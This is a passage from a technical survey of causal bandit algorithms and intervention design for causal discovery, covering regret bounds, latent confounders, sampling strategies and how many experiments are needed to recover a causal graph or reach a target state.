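1. Find the variables upstream of the reward by checking whose settings change its distribution.
2. Find the arrows among them. The algorithm repeatedly fixes a large random group of variables and looks for effects among the rest. Fixing the group blocks many indirect routes, which makes the direct arrows easier to identify.
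3. Test for confounders by the rule above.
4. List the possibly optimal sets and run UCB on their arms.

The regret bound has a term for each stage. The term for finding the upstream variables grows roughly in proportion to n. The term for finding arrows and confounders grows with the number of upstream variables and the square of the maximum number of neighbours. Neither term depends on T. The term for UCB grows like log T for each suboptimal arm, and some graphs still leave exponentially many such arms.

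Testing for a confounder takes more trials than any other kind of test. To check whether Xᵢ and Xⱼ have a hidden common cause, the experimenter fixes their other parents and compares the distribution of Xⱼ when Xᵢ is set to some value with its distribution when Xᵢ takes that value on its own. If Xᵢ takes that value in only 5 percent of the trials where it isn't set, the other 95 percent can't be used in the comparison.

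The bound reflects this through η, the smallest probability of any value that can occur. An ancestor test needs about 8/ε² trials per intervention, and the second batch in a confounder test needs about 16/(ηγ²), each multiplied by a logarithm. Here ε is the minimum effect of an upstream variable and γ is the minimum difference that a confounder makes. With ε = γ = 0.01 and η = 0.05, the figures before the logarithms are 80,000 and 3.2 million.

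Elahi and colleagues used these values in simulations with binary variables, drawing 50 random graphs for each setting. Their algorithm needed fewer trials than one that tests for every confounder among the upstream variables. The difference shrank as confounders became more common, because more of them then affect the list.

They also measured regret on graphs of 10, 15 and 20 nodes, over horizons of around 10⁸ rounds. The algorithm again did better than full discovery. Almost all the regret came from the discovery phase, because the lists of possibly optimal sets were short and UCB settled quickly. A small system may not need a discovery phase at that horizon. With ten binary variables, an experimenter could play each of the 59,049 arms about 1,700 times in 10⁸ rounds and estimate its expected reward to within about one percentage point. Twenty variables give about 3.5 billion arms, too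 many to try each one even once in that many rounds.

The simulations set the failure parameter δ to 0.99. The theorem guarantees the correct list with probability at least 1 − 2δ, which is negative here, so the theorem guarantees nothing. If 0.99 was meant as the confidence level, δ should have been about 0.005. Even δ = 0.01, which guarantees a probability of at least 98 percent, would require about 3.3 times as many random groups in the second step. Both methods ran with the same δ, so the comparison between them may still hold, but the trial counts are too low for the theorem to guarantee a reliable result.

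### When effects are weaker than assumed

All these guarantees assume that every relevant effect is either zero or larger than some known minimum. The algorithms need these minimums to set the number of trials and the threshold for distinguishing an effect from noise. Lu and colleagues, for example, treat a change in average reward as real if it exceeds Δ/2.

The search can miss a strong cause of the reward when a variable upstream of it has only a weak effect. Suppose X₉ is the reward's parent in a chain of nine binary variables, and its best setting raises the expected reward by 0.4. If each link passes on half of the effect, the best setting of X₅ raises the reward by only 0.025. The search begins at X₅, the central node. With Δ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.05, so the search wrongly discards X₅ and everything downstream of it, including X₉. The remaining variables have even weaker effects,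 so the experimenter loses almost 0.4 per round from then on.

Collecting more data at the same threshold makes this error more certain. Lowering Δ to 0.025 fixes the error but raises the number of trials per tested value from about 25,000 to about 408,000, because that number grows with 1/Δ².

Missing a weak confounder can be much less harmful. Suppose the only arrow is X → Y, and the experimenter overlooks a confounder because E[Y | X = x] differs from E[Y | do(X = x)] by at most 0.005 for every x. The experimenter then drops the option of doing nothing. The expected reward from doing nothing is an average of E[Y | X = x] over x, so it can exceed the expected reward from the best setting of X by at most 0.005. The loss here is no larger than the largest undetected difference, whereas in the chain a small undetected effect led to a large loss. Setting a single minimum size for all effects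 does not distinguish between these cases.

Exact cancellations, as in the exclusive-or example, also violate the assumptions of Elahi and colleagues. Setting X₁ does not change the distribution of X₂, and setting X₂ does not change the distribution of the reward, so their tests would miss both arrows. Setting X₁ does change the reward, so the algorithm would learn the graph X₁ → Y, which is wrong but still leads to the best arm.

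### Choosing arms with the graph left incomplete

Plentiful observational data may make it possible to shorten the list of arms before any discovery trials. Park and Lee start from a partial ancestral graph, which summarises what can be inferred about causal directions from conditional independences when there may be latent confounders. They find every set of variables that is possibly optimal in at least one of the ancestral graphs that the partial ancestral graph represents. The combined list contains a best arm whichever of these graphs is correct.

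In one of their examples, A and B each have a link to Y but none to each other, and the data rule out the pattern A → Y ← B. At most one of A and B can therefore cause Y, so there is no reason to set both. With binary variables, this reduces the nine arms to five: doing nothing, or setting A or B to either value. The combined list can still be longer than necessary. Here the experimenter can also drop the do-nothing arm, because at least one of A and B has no effect on Y, and setting that variable gives the same expected reward as doing nothing.

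To check whether a set belongs on the list, the algorithm needs to consider the possible edge directions only around the variables in the set and the reward, and can leave the rest of the graph undetermined. This work, by Park and Lee, revises *Structural Causal Bandits under Markov Equivalence* (Park, Arditi and colleagues, 2025). It gives a counterexample to one of that paper's graphical conditions and replaces its arm counts and regret results.

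In *Causal Bandit Over Unknown Graphs*, Zhao and Zhou (2025) learn which variables to adjust for instead of learning the graph. They study linear systems with normal noise, in which each arm sets one variable to 1 or −1. The best arm need not set a parent of the reward, Y. For example, if setting X to 1 raises A and B by 1 each, and each of those increases raises Y by 1, then setting X to 1 raises Y by 2, while setting A or B to 1 raises it by only 1.

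For each arm, their algorithm uses observational data to estimate the effect after adjusting for various sets of other variables. A set is valid if adjusting for it gives the correct effect, whatever the graph looks like. The algorithm compares each estimate with the average reward from trials of that arm, and rejects the set if the two differ by more than sampling error can explain. It then combines the trial results with the estimates from the remaining sets, so the observational data make the confidence margins in UCB smaller. The method also requires that the bias from adjusting for a set be either zero or at least some fixed amount.

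Suppose each round provides m experimental and n observational samples, and earlier records are plentiful. Without latent confounders, the regret is of order √(T log T/(m + n)), so the number of arms does not appear in the leading term. For an ordinary bandit algorithm with 100 arms, the bound would be ten times as large even if all m + n samples were experimental. With latent confounders, the K₁ arms that have no valid adjustment set, or none that the data can identify, add a term of order √(K₁T log T/m). In simulations, the algorithm had lower regret than both standard UCB and the central-node method of Lu and colleagues. The algorithm does not need to identify the reward's parents, and Shahverdikondori and colleagues prove that minimising worst-case regret does not require doing so.

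## When learning the graph slows optimisation

Parent searches use trials to find the reward's direct causes before they start to optimise. Shahverdikondori and colleagues ask whether those trials are worthwhile for an experimenter who only wants low regret. They assume causal sufficiency and hard interventions, let the experimenter intervene on at most m of the n variables in each round, and assume nothing about the equations. In this setting, learning the parents can reduce the reward earned without improving the choice of arm.

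### An action that pays but teaches nothing

The main example works like a panel of ten switches, all off at the start of each round. If someone turns on the first three, the other seven come on automatically. The expected reward is 1 when three particular switches are all on and 0 otherwise. The experimenter knows the wiring but not which three switches determine the reward, and can set only three switches per round.

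Turning on the first three switches always earns the reward because it turns on all ten, so the experimenter learns nothing about which three matter. To test another set of three, such as switches 2, 5 and 9, the experimenter has to turn on just those three. If the first three are the ones that matter, every such test loses 1 in reward.

The best action is the same whichever trio matters, so knowing the parents has no value here in Howard's sense. An experimenter who still wants to identify them must give up reward. Shahverdikondori and colleagues prove that if the probability of naming the wrong parents after T rounds falls as fast as exp(−T^α), the worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to T^α. Playing all arms equally often achieves α = 1, so the parents are not especially hard to find. But this strategy loses almost 1 unit of reward per round, because at most two of the 960 ways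 to set three switches earn the reward.

The proof gives a lower bound on the number of tests needed to rule out a rival trio. When the noise has variance 1, a method that errs with probability at most δ on every version of the problem must test the rival at least 2·ln(1/(4δ)) times on average. For δ = 1 percent, that is 6.4 tests. Applying the same argument to all 119 rivals gives a total loss of at least 766. Reducing δ to 0.01 percent raises this to about 1,860.

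These losses don't grow with T, so they matter little to an experimenter with a million rounds ahead. An experimenter could test each rival parent set √T times and still have regret of order √T, the usual worst-case rate, while the error probability fell exponentially in √T. The theorem in Shahverdikondori and colleagues therefore supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that no algorithm with the optimal regret rate can also identify the parents with high probability. The number of rival sets can be a bigger obstacle. With 50 variables and five parents there are over 2.1 million of them, and keeping the error probability to 1 percent means losing at least 13.6 million in reward.

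The example is deliberately extreme, as Shahverdikondori and colleagues acknowledge, because no switch ever changes by chance. Suppose instead that each of the last seven switches stays off 5 percent of the time when the first three are on. In 1,000 rounds of the best action, each will be off about 50 times. If the average reward is still close to 1 in the rounds when a given switch is off, that switch is not a parent. Once the experimenter has ruled out all seven, the first three must be the parents, and the experimenter has learned this without giving up any reward. Shahverdikondori and colleagues expect the conflict to be weaker in such systems but don't calculate how much weaker.

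### Sampling arms at random

Under causal sufficiency, an arm that sets every variable affects the reward only through the values it gives the reward's parents, so many arms have the same reward distribution. If an experimenter can set ten variables with three values each, and two of them are parents, there are 59,049 full assignments but only nine combinations of parent values. At least a ninth of the assignments are therefore optimal, and the experimenter can find one without knowing which two variables are the parents.

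The algorithm of Shahverdikondori and colleagues draws a random sample of arms and runs UCB on it. The sample size is the number of arms per optimal arm multiplied by ln √T, where T is the number of rounds. If one arm in nine is optimal and T = 10,000, this is 9 × 4.6, which rounds up to 42 arms. The probability that none of the 42 is optimal is (8/9)⁴², about 0.7 percent. With expected rewards between 0 and 1, this risk adds at most about 71 to the expected regret.

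With 42 arms, the worst-case bound for UCB is about 2.2 times the bound for someone who knows the parents and plays nine arms. With all 59,049 arms, it would be 37 times the 42-arm bound, and 10,000 rounds would not be enough to try each arm once.

An experimenter who can set fewer variables has to sample more arms, because a random choice of variables may leave out a parent:

| Variables set per round | Arms | Optimal arms, at least | Arms sampled for T = 10,000 |
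|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59,049 | 1 in 9 | 42 |
| 6 | 153,090 | 1 in 27 | 125 |
| 4 | 17,010 | 1 in 67.5 | 311 |
| 2 | 405 | 1 in 405 | 405 |
| 1 | 30 | 1 in 30 | 30 |

Sampling saves nothing in the last two rows. The table counts only arms that set the maximum number of variables, because setting one more variable never lowers the best achievable reward. The experimenter has already fixed everything upstream of the first unset variable in the causal order, so that variable's natural values affect the reward just as set values would. Leaving it unset gives the average reward over those values, and the best fixed value does at least as well.

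### What knowing the graph would add

Shahverdikondori and colleagues also prove limits on what any strategy can achieve. Let p be the number of parents, K the number of values per variable, and C(n, p) the number of ways to choose p variables from n. If the experimenter can set at least p variables per round, every strategy has worst-case regret of order at least

√(T · max{(K − 1)^p · C(n, p)/C(m, p), K^p})

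Up to logarithmic factors, the regret of the random-sampling algorithm is at most of order √(T · K^p · C(n, p)/C(m, p)). When the experimenter can set all n variables (m = n), the ratio C(n, p)/C(m, p) is 1, and both bounds are of order √(T · K^p). Someone who knows the parents gets the same rate, so knowing the full graph does not improve it.

Being told the parents helps if some variables have to be left alone. In the table row with four variables set per round, it would leave nine arms and divide the bound by about 2.7. But the lower limit also applies to strategies that try to learn the parents, so in the worst case they can't gain this advantage through their own trials. The limit holds even for an experimenter who already knows every arrow among the other variables, because an arrow may represent an influence too weak to detect. Lu and colleagues' parent search avoids this limit by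 assuming a minimum effect size.

The upper and lower bounds agree up to logarithmic factors if K is at least of the order of p. For binary variables, K is only 2, so the gap can be wide. With ten binary variables, two parents and four variables set per round, the bounds differ by a factor of two before logarithms, and more parents can widen the gap. If the experimenter can't set all the parents at once, a similar lower bound shows that running UCB on every arm of the maximum size is close to optimal when K is large enough.

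### Not knowing the number of parents

The experimenter needs to know p, the number of parents, to choose the sample size. Suppose all ten variables can be set and the experimenter draws 42 arms, assuming there are two parents. If there are actually five, only one arm in 243 may be optimal, and the sample has about a 16 percent chance of containing one. A sample large enough for five parents has 1,120 arms, which makes the UCB bound about five times higher than necessary if there are only two.

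No algorithm can avoid this problem entirely. When the experimenter can set every variable, Shahverdikondori and colleagues prove that the product of an algorithm's worst-case regrets for p₁ parents and for a larger number p₂ is at least of order T · K^(p₂). With three values per variable (K = 3), p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 5, this bound is 243T, whereas matching the ideal rate in both cases would give 27T. The algorithm must therefore exceed the two ideal rates by factors whose product is nine, such as a factor of three in each case.

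The second algorithm, which does not need p as an input, works in phases. The first phase draws many random arms, and each later phase draws half as many new arms as the one before and lasts twice as long. After each phase, the algorithm adds a "mixture arm", which repeats a randomly chosen action from that phase and so has an expected reward equal to the phase's average. If a later phase draws too few new arms to include a good one, UCB can still play the mixture arms.

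When all variables can be set, the regret over T rounds is of order √T · K^(p − 1/2), up to logarithmic factors, where K is the number of values per variable and p is the number of parents. With K = 3, this matches the ideal rate for one parent, but is 1.7 times the ideal for two parents and nine times the ideal for five. Apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can improve on these rates for one number of parents without doing worse for another.

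### More than a twentyfold reduction in simulations

Shahverdikondori and colleagues compared both algorithms with standard UCB and with the randomised parent search of Konobeev and colleagues. They used random causal graphs with eight variables of three values each, where the reward had one parent and the experimenter could set three or six variables per round. The expected reward for each value of the parent was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Over 10,000 rounds and 100 repetitions, the new algorithms had less than a twentieth of the regret of either baseline.

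Random sampling may account for only part of this difference, because the simulations used modified versions of the algorithms. The modified first algorithm also counted a reward as a sample for another arm whenever the observed values matched that arm's settings. This can bias the estimate for that arm, because a variable that takes a value naturally may be correlated with the reward through a common cause. Shahverdikondori and colleagues note that the modification can cause high regret in some systems, although it lowered average regret in their tests. Standard UCB did not share rewards between arms. The modified second algorithm reused samples from earlier phases and, after the first phase, chose the arms with the highest average rewards so far instead of drawing new ones at random.

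Standard UCB was at a particular disadvantage when the experimenter set six variables per round, because that gives 20,412 arms for only 10,000 rounds. So few rounds also leave a parent search little time to make up for the regret from its initial search. Using a single parent did favour the parent search, which has to be repeated for each parent. Shahverdikondori and colleagues left it out of further tests with up to eight parents because its regret was too high.

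### Why latent confounders change the answer

Elahi and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion because they study an experimenter who uses the graph to list the possibly optimal sets and then plays only the arms on that list. They call it necessary to detect certain latent confounders, and show that missing one can make regret grow in proportion to T. This happens when the missing confounder removes the best set from the list, so the experimenter never tries it. Someone who keeps playing every arm doesn't need the list and will eventually find the best arm, usually with much more regret along the way.

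Random full assignments cannot replace such a list when there are latent confounders. In the exclusive-or example, any arm that sets both X₁ and X₂ has an expected reward of 0.5. The best arm sets X₁ to 1 and does not intervene on X₂, so no sample of full assignments will include it.

Sampling from all arms, including those that leave some variables alone, would fix this but save much less. The method relies on many arms being equally good, but latent confounders can make it important to leave particular variables alone. In Lee and Bareinboim's five-variable system, the best arm might be a single setting of A and B with C, D and E left alone, one arm out of 243. Elahi and colleagues prove a regret bound for their discovery method, but they don't prove that discovery is the most efficient approach when there are latent confounders.

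### Additive rewards

When every variable can be set, knowing the graph does not improve the worst-case rate, so any improvement has to come from other assumptions. Malek, Aglietti and Chiappa (2023), in *Additive Causal Bandits with Unknown Graph*, had already pointed out that an experimenter who sets every variable does not need to find the reward's parents. They aim to find an arm within a chosen tolerance of the best, with high probability and in as few trials as possible. They allow latent confounders, except between the reward and its ancestors.

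Finding the best combination of parent values can be very hard without further assumptions. Suppose the expected reward is the same for every combination except one, which is slightly better. Trying the other combinations reveals nothing about which one is best, so the number of trials needed grows in proportion to the number of combinations. Five parents with three values each have 243 combinations, and ten have 59,049.

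Malek and colleagues therefore assume that each parent makes a separate contribution to the reward:

Y = f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + … + noise

with one term for each parent. With ten three-valued variables, the experimenter now has to estimate only 30 contributions, one for each value of each variable, with those of the non-parents equal to zero. The experimenter sees only their sum but can separate them by regression.

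The MODL algorithm sets every variable in every trial. In each phase, it uses the remaining values of each variable equally often and estimates each value's contribution. It then drops any value that appears worse than that variable's best value by more than the current tolerance, and halves the tolerance for the next phase. With 3,000 trials and 30 contributions to estimate, each value appears in 1,000 trials during the first phase. An experimenter who changed one variable at a time and divided the trials equally would have only 100 per value.

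Malek and colleagues compared MODL with a method that first searches for the parents, one variable at a time, and then runs MODL on the variables it finds. They also compared it with an ideal version that was given the parents from the start. They used random systems with 10 or 30 variables and averaged the results over 20 systems with 50 runs each. MODL needed far fewer trials than the parents-first method, and its performance was closer to that of the ideal version.

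MODL can still identify the parents as a by-product, because the values of a non-parent all contribute the same amount to the reward. If every parent has at least one pair of values whose contributions differ by at least a known amount, the parents can be identified from the final estimates with high probability. Optimisation and identification support each other here, unlike in the switch example, where the reward is far from additive and changing one switch alone does nothing. MODL still needs many trials to rule out small differences between the values of a non-parent, but it can stop earlier if the number of parents is known.

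The results depend heavily on the reward being additive. When Malek and colleagues added terms that multiplied the values of two, three or four parents, performance got much worse. The quality of the parents-first method's final choice fell even more, because the method was more likely to miss a parent.

### Linear systems

Learning the graph can be worthwhile in a linear system. *Linear Causal Bandits* (Yan and Tajer, 2024) studies soft interventions that change how strongly a variable responds to its parents. Each arm is a choice of which variables to change, so 20 variables give about a million arms. But if no variable has more than three parents, at most 120 weights determine the expected rewards of all these arms, 60 for the variables when left alone and 60 for when they are changed.

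The experimenter needs to know the parents of every variable upstream of the reward, as well as the reward's own parents, because the interventions here are soft and changes further upstream still reach the reward. Yan and Tajer first intervene on each variable separately and record which averages change. This shows which variables are upstream of which. They then use the lasso to choose each variable's parents from the variables upstream of it. With high probability this step finds every parent, though it may also include some variables that are not parents.

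Write d for the maximum number of parents and L for the number of arrows in the longest causal path. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is of order

(κd)^(L − 1/2) · √T + d + RN

where N is the number of variables and R measures how hard it is to detect the effect of an intervention. With a known graph, the bound is d^(L − 1/2) · √T. The terms d + RN are a one-off cost of learning the graph, which becomes less important as T grows. The factor κ reflects the extra variables included as parents, and it multiplies the part of the regret that keeps growing. By Yan and Tajer's formula, κ is at least 9. For paths of three arrows, this makes the guarantee at least 243 times weaker than the guarantee for a known graph.

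The one-time search for the causal order can also take many rounds. The method assumes that an intervention on any variable shifts the average of every downstream variable by more than η. If the variables' overall size is at most ten times η, the formula gives about 650,000 rounds to find the causal order of 20 variables with 95 percent confidence. The assumption also rules out systems like the switch panel, where turning on one of the first three switches has no effect on the others.

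Other methods for linear systems try to learn less of the graph or to control the most harmful errors. Peng, Zhang and Mitra (*Asymmetric Graph Error Control with Low Complexity in Causal Bandits*, 2024) also study soft interventions, but learn only part of the graph and focus on avoiding missed arrows. Zhao and Zhou learn adjustment sets for hard interventions and do not need to assume faithfulness.

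Zhao and Zhou's algorithm has to play every arm often enough to tell valid adjustment sets from invalid ones. Suppose an invalid set biases the estimate by at least 0.2, the noise constant in the bound is 1, and each round provides one experimental sample. The theorem then requires about 29,000 plays of each arm by round 10,000, which is impossible because that exceeds the total number of rounds. For weak biases, the guarantee is useful only over much longer horizons.

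### The price of adapting to structure that may be absent

An experimenter may not know whether some observed variables form a separator, meaning that once their values are known, the choice of action provides no further information about the reward. For example, 100 treatments might affect survival only through blood pressure, recorded in five bands. If the experimenter knows how each treatment changes blood pressure, they only need to learn the survival rate in each of the five bands, instead of a separate rate for each treatment. This would reduce the worst-case regret bound by a factor of about 4.5.

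*Causal Bandits without prior knowledge using separating sets* (2020) estimates separators from the data during the experiment. Its proof assumes correct separators and gives the same regret bound as standard UCB. In simulations with an unknown graph, its algorithms clearly outperformed standard ones when the causal discovery method worked reasonably well.

Relying on a false separator can lead a learner to choose a worse treatment. Suppose two treatments have the same effect on blood pressure but one also damages the kidneys. A learner who judges treatments only by blood pressure can't tell them apart and may keep giving the harmful one. Ignoring blood pressure avoids this error but takes more experiments than necessary if blood pressure is a genuine separator.

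Bilodeau, Wang and Roy (2022), in *Adaptively Exploiting d-Separators with Causal Bandits*, developed an algorithm that does not need to know whether the observed variables form a separator. It achieves the optimal regret rate when they do, and has much lower regret than earlier causal bandit algorithms when they do not. Bilodeau and colleagues also show that no algorithm can achieve the best rate in both cases, a trade-off like the one that arises when the number of parents is unknown.

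Liu, Attias and Roy (2024), in *Causal Bandits: The Pareto Optimal Frontier of Adaptivity*, work out which combinations of the two rates are possible. They also connect the problem to linear bandits. If Z is a separator, the expected reward of action a is

E[Y | do(a)] = Σ_z P(Z = z | do(a)) · E[Y | Z = z]

When the probabilities are known, an action's expected outcome is a sum of a few unknown averages with known weights, so trials of different actions can together estimate those averages. Liu, Attias and Roy show that the benefit is limited when the learner does not know these probabilities. In the medical example, knowing that treatments work only through blood pressure helps little if the experimenter does not know how each treatment changes blood pressure.

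## How many interventions: recovering the graph or reaching a target

Bandit methods measure the reward lost by experimenting. Much of the work on causal discovery instead counts interventions, and assumes that each one yields enough data to reveal its effects without error. This suits a laboratory where preparing an intervention is expensive and measuring the result is cheap. The number of interventions needed depends heavily on whether the experimenter wants the whole causal graph or only enough of it to reach a goal.

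### Numbering the variables in binary

*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) proves that, under causal sufficiency, ⌊log₂ N⌋ + 1 experiments are enough to find the causal graph of N variables if each experiment can randomise any number of them independently (⌊ ⌋ means rounding down). Some graphs need that many. For 1,000 variables, ten experiments are enough.

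What an experiment reveals about two variables depends on how many of them it randomises:

- If it randomises one, it shows whether that variable directly causes the other. If there is no direct effect, the arrow may still run the other way.
- If it randomises neither, it shows whether there is an arrow between them, but often not its direction.
- If it randomises both, it shows nothing, because randomising cuts any arrow between them.

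Every pair therefore needs an experiment that randomises exactly one of the two, and another that randomises either neither or only the other one. Binary numbers provide the first of these. Label eight variables V₀ to V₇ and write each label with three binary digits, so that V₅ is 101. Each of the first three experiments randomises the variables that have a 1 in a particular place:

| Experiment | Variables randomised |
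|---|---|
| 1 | V₄, V₅, V₆, V₇ |
| 2 | V₂, V₃, V₆, V₇ |
| 3 | V₁, V₃, V₅, V₇ |
| 4 | None |

Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomises only one variable of the pair. The fourth experiment is necessary because the first three all randomise V₇. They can show that V₇ causes V₀, but they can't distinguish V₀ → V₇ from no arrow. With only V₀ to V₆, three experiments are enough.

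An experimenter who can randomise only one variable at a time needs N − 1 experiments in the worst case to recover the causal graph of N variables, even if they use earlier results to choose each experiment.

If each experiment can randomise up to k variables, with k below N/2, Eberhardt and colleagues give a design with (N/k − 1) + (N/2k)·log₂ k experiments. For 64 variables and k = 8, this is 19, but 14 are enough. If the variables are arranged in an eight-by-eight grid, seven experiments can each randomise a different row, and seven more can each randomise a different column. Any two variables are in different rows or different columns, so some experiment randomises exactly one of them, and several randomise neither. This contradicts Eberhardt and colleagues' statement that the number given by their formula is also necessary in the worst case. Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Design of Experiment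 for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph*, describe the formula only as an upper bound.

### When observation has already found the links

If the experimenter already knows the Markov equivalence class from observational data, the number of further experiments needed depends on the largest clique whose arrows all have unknown directions. If that clique has c variables, log₂ c experiments, rounded up, are enough and in the worst case necessary. Eberhardt conjectured this, and Hauser and Bühlmann proved it in *Two Optimal Strategies for Active Learning of Causal Models From Interventional Data* (2012).

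The binary argument still works, but now only linked variables need different labels. *Experimental Design for Cost-Aware Learning of Causal Graphs* (Lindgren, Kocaoglu and colleagues, 2018) describes this as colouring the graph so that no two linked variables share a colour, then numbering the colours in binary. In an equivalence class, the undirected links never form a loop of four or more variables without a shortcut across it, so the number of colours needed equals the size of the largest clique. A chain of 1,000 variables needs two colours, so one experiment that randomises every other variable reveals the direction of every link. If all 1,000 variables are linked to one another, ten experiments are needed in the worst case.

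Cliques are hard because one arrow's direction reveals little about the others, whereas outside cliques one direction can determine many others. Suppose A → B is known, B and C are linked, and A and C are not. The link between B and C must then be B → C, because A → B ← C would have shown up in the observational data. This is one of four inference rules known as Meek's rules.

In the chain, an experimenter can instead intervene on the middle variable, see which half contains the chain's source, and use Meek's rule to direct the edges in the other half. Repeating this on the half that contains the source takes at most nine single-variable interventions. The alternating design needs only one experiment, but it manipulates 500 variables.

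### Costs and practical limits

Lindgren and colleagues study designs in which each variable has its own cost per randomisation. A variable is randomised once for each 1 in its binary label, so expensive variables should get labels with few 1s. Suppose a hub variable is linked to nine others that are not linked to each other. Randomising the hub costs 100, and randomising any of the others costs 5. Randomising either the hub alone or the nine others together will direct all nine arrows in one experiment, but randomising the nine costs 45 instead of 100.

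A design with the fewest experiments is easy to compute here, but finding the cheapest design is NP-hard, even if every variable costs the same to intervene on. Lindgren and colleagues give a greedy method whose cost is at most slightly more than twice the minimum.

These designs fix all experiments in advance. In *From Observation to Orientation*, Elrefaey and Pan (2025) instead choose each experiment after seeing the results of the last one. In every round, an integer program selects which variables to randomise so as to test the most undecided relations, subject to a budget and a limit on how many variables the experimenter can randomise together. Meek's rules then direct whatever edges they can.

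In simulations, the program's median number of rounds was never higher than that of random choice, but the reduction varied widely. It exceeded 40 rounds on a benchmark network of 109 variables in which one hub has 106 links. On a network of 724 variables, it was almost zero because observational data had already settled the direction of many arrows. The simulations compared the program only with random choice, and they assumed a correct equivalence class and error-free independence tests. The program gives the same weight to every arrow whose direction is undecided, whether or not that direction matters to a later decision.

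### What latent confounders add

If there may be latent confounders, two variables can be dependent without any arrow between them, so an experiment that randomises neither can't replace one that randomises only one of them. Addanki, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Intervention Design for Causal Discovery with Latents*, show that for every pair of variables, the experimenter must randomise each at least once without the other. If each variable has a binary label with a 1 for every experiment that randomises it, no label may have a 1 everywhere another label does. Four digits allow at most six such labels and five allow ten, so eight variables now need five experiments. These experiments reveal only which variables are upstream of which. Addanki and colleagues also give a method that finds such designs at no more than twice the minimum cost.

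Finding the direct arrows can take far more experiments. Eberhardt and colleagues conjectured that 2·log₂ N experiments would always be enough to determine the causal relations among N measured variables. A lemma in Xu and Zhang implies that this is too few if independence tests are the only evidence. Suppose each variable causes all later ones, and every pair also shares a latent confounder. To test whether V₁ directly causes V₅, the experimenter has to randomise V₁ to V₄ together and leave V₅ alone. Otherwise, an indirect effect through a confounded intermediate variable can look like a direct one. The corresponding experiment for any later variable must randomise V₅, so each variable after the first needs its own experiment. Eight variables therefore need at least seven experiments, one more than the conjectured six.

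### Moving a system to a target state

Many experimenters want to change a system but don't need its full graph. *Matching a Desired Causal State via Shift Interventions* (Zhang, Squires and Uhler, 2021) gives the example of a biologist trying to turn one type of cell into another by altering gene expression. The biologist knows the average expression of each gene in both cell types and looks for shifts that move every average to its target. Unlike someone searching for the highest reward, the biologist can tell when the search is over, because every average matches its target.

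Suppose B := 2A + noise and C := A + B + noise, where the noise terms have mean 0. The averages of A, B and C are 1, 2 and 3, and their targets are 2, 4 and 5. Shifting each variable by the gap between its average and its target (1, 2 and 2) gives 2, 6 and 10, which overshoots because the shifts to A and B also raise the variables downstream. Shifting only A by 1 gives 2, 4 and 6, so A and B reach their targets, and shifting C by −1 then brings it to 5.

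The same procedure proves that a solution always exists. It takes the variables in causal order and shifts each one by the remaining gap between its average and the target. A shift affects nothing upstream, so it never disturbs an average that already matches. The solution is also unique. If two solutions differed, some variable would be the first in causal order to receive different shifts. Its parents would behave identically under both solutions, so its averages would differ, and at most one could match the target.

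When the graph is known, the experimenter can find the unmatched variables with no other unmatched variable upstream, shift each by its gap, measure again and repeat. Zhang and colleagues call this procedure upstream search. It doesn't require knowing the effect sizes in advance.

### Searching upstream without knowing the directions

If some directions are unknown, the experimenter starts from the equivalence class and sets aside the variables that already match. The remaining variables form groups, each connected by links of unknown direction. Zhang and colleagues prove that each group contains exactly one source, a variable with no parent in the group. If no known arrow enters the group, its source is one of the variables to shift next.

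Shifting several variables together can reveal the source directly. If A raises B by half of its own change and the experimenter shifts both by 1, the average of A rises by 1 and that of B by 1.5. A rises only by the amount it was shifted, so it is upstream of B. With no limit on the number of variables, shifting the whole group finds its source in one intervention. In practice the number is often limited, because altering too many genes at once can kill the cell.

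When each intervention can target at most S variables, one of the paper's two strategies starts with a central clique. Removing this clique leaves pieces that each contain at most half of the remaining cliques. Intervening on it reveals edge directions that show where to continue, much as in a search for the reward's parent that starts from a central node.

The paper's main example joins r cliques of four variables each, and the target requires a shift only at the source of the whole graph. When neighbouring cliques share one variable and the experimenter can shift one variable at a time, recovering the full graph takes at least one intervention per clique, because every clique contains arrows whose directions can't be inferred from the rest of the graph. Finding the source under the same conditions takes at most 3·⌈log₂(r + 1)⌉ interventions. For 1,000 cliques, that is at most 30 interventions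 to find the source, compared with at least 1,000 to recover the graph.

This gap depends on the limit on how many variables each experiment can randomise. Without that limit, two experiments recover the entire graph however many cliques there are, because the largest clique has only four variables.

For a general group whose largest clique has m variables, any strategy needs at least (m − 1)/S interventions, rounded up, to find the source in the worst case. In that case, the largest clique is upstream of everything else, and each intervention hits the clique's most downstream remaining variables, ruling out only S candidates. The strategies of Zhang and colleagues need at most log₂(r + 1) times as many, rounded up, where r is the number of cliques in the group. In a single clique of 100 variables with S = 1, finding the source can therefore take 99 interventions, as many as recovering the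 full graph.

Zhang and colleagues compared their strategies with one that learns the full graph first, using 100 simulated problems per setting. They counted how many more interventions each strategy needed than upstream search on a known graph. With 100 variables and one variable per intervention, learning the full graph first needed the most interventions, and the number of extra interventions was the same whatever the target. On graphs of 1,000 variables, it needed more than 80 extra interventions. Upstream search with randomly chosen interventions needed fewer, and the paper's strategies needed up to 25 percent fewer extra interventions than this random version. Much of the reduction therefore came from trying only to reach the target instead of learning the full graph.

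The theory assumes causal sufficiency and enough data to measure every effect exactly. Identifying variables that don't need a shift also requires that effects never cancel. If X₃ = X₁ + 2X₂ and the solution shifts the three variables by 1, −1 and 1, the average of X₃ stays the same even though X₃ needs a shift. The algorithm still finds the solution in such cases, but may need more interventions. Matching the averages also doesn't guarantee that the cells will behave alike in other respects. In linear systems with normal noise, fixed shifts change only the averages.

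### Directing only some of the arrows

An experimenter may also need the directions of a few particular arrows, such as those among genes known to be relevant to melanoma. Choo and Shiragur (2023), in *Subset verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs*, compare two tasks, verification and search. In verification, someone who knows the true graph picks the fewest interventions that would prove the directions of these arrows. In search, the experimenter has to learn the directions without knowing the graph.

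Reaching a target can take far fewer interventions than recovering the whole graph. Suppose 20 variables are all linked to one another and divided into ten pairs, and the experimenter wants to know only the direction of the arrow within each pair. Suppose also that one member of each pair is in the first half of the true causal order and the other is in the second. An intervention on the tenth variable in that order shows which variables are upstream of it and which are downstream. Since causes can't form a cycle, this one intervention gives the direction of all ten target arrows.

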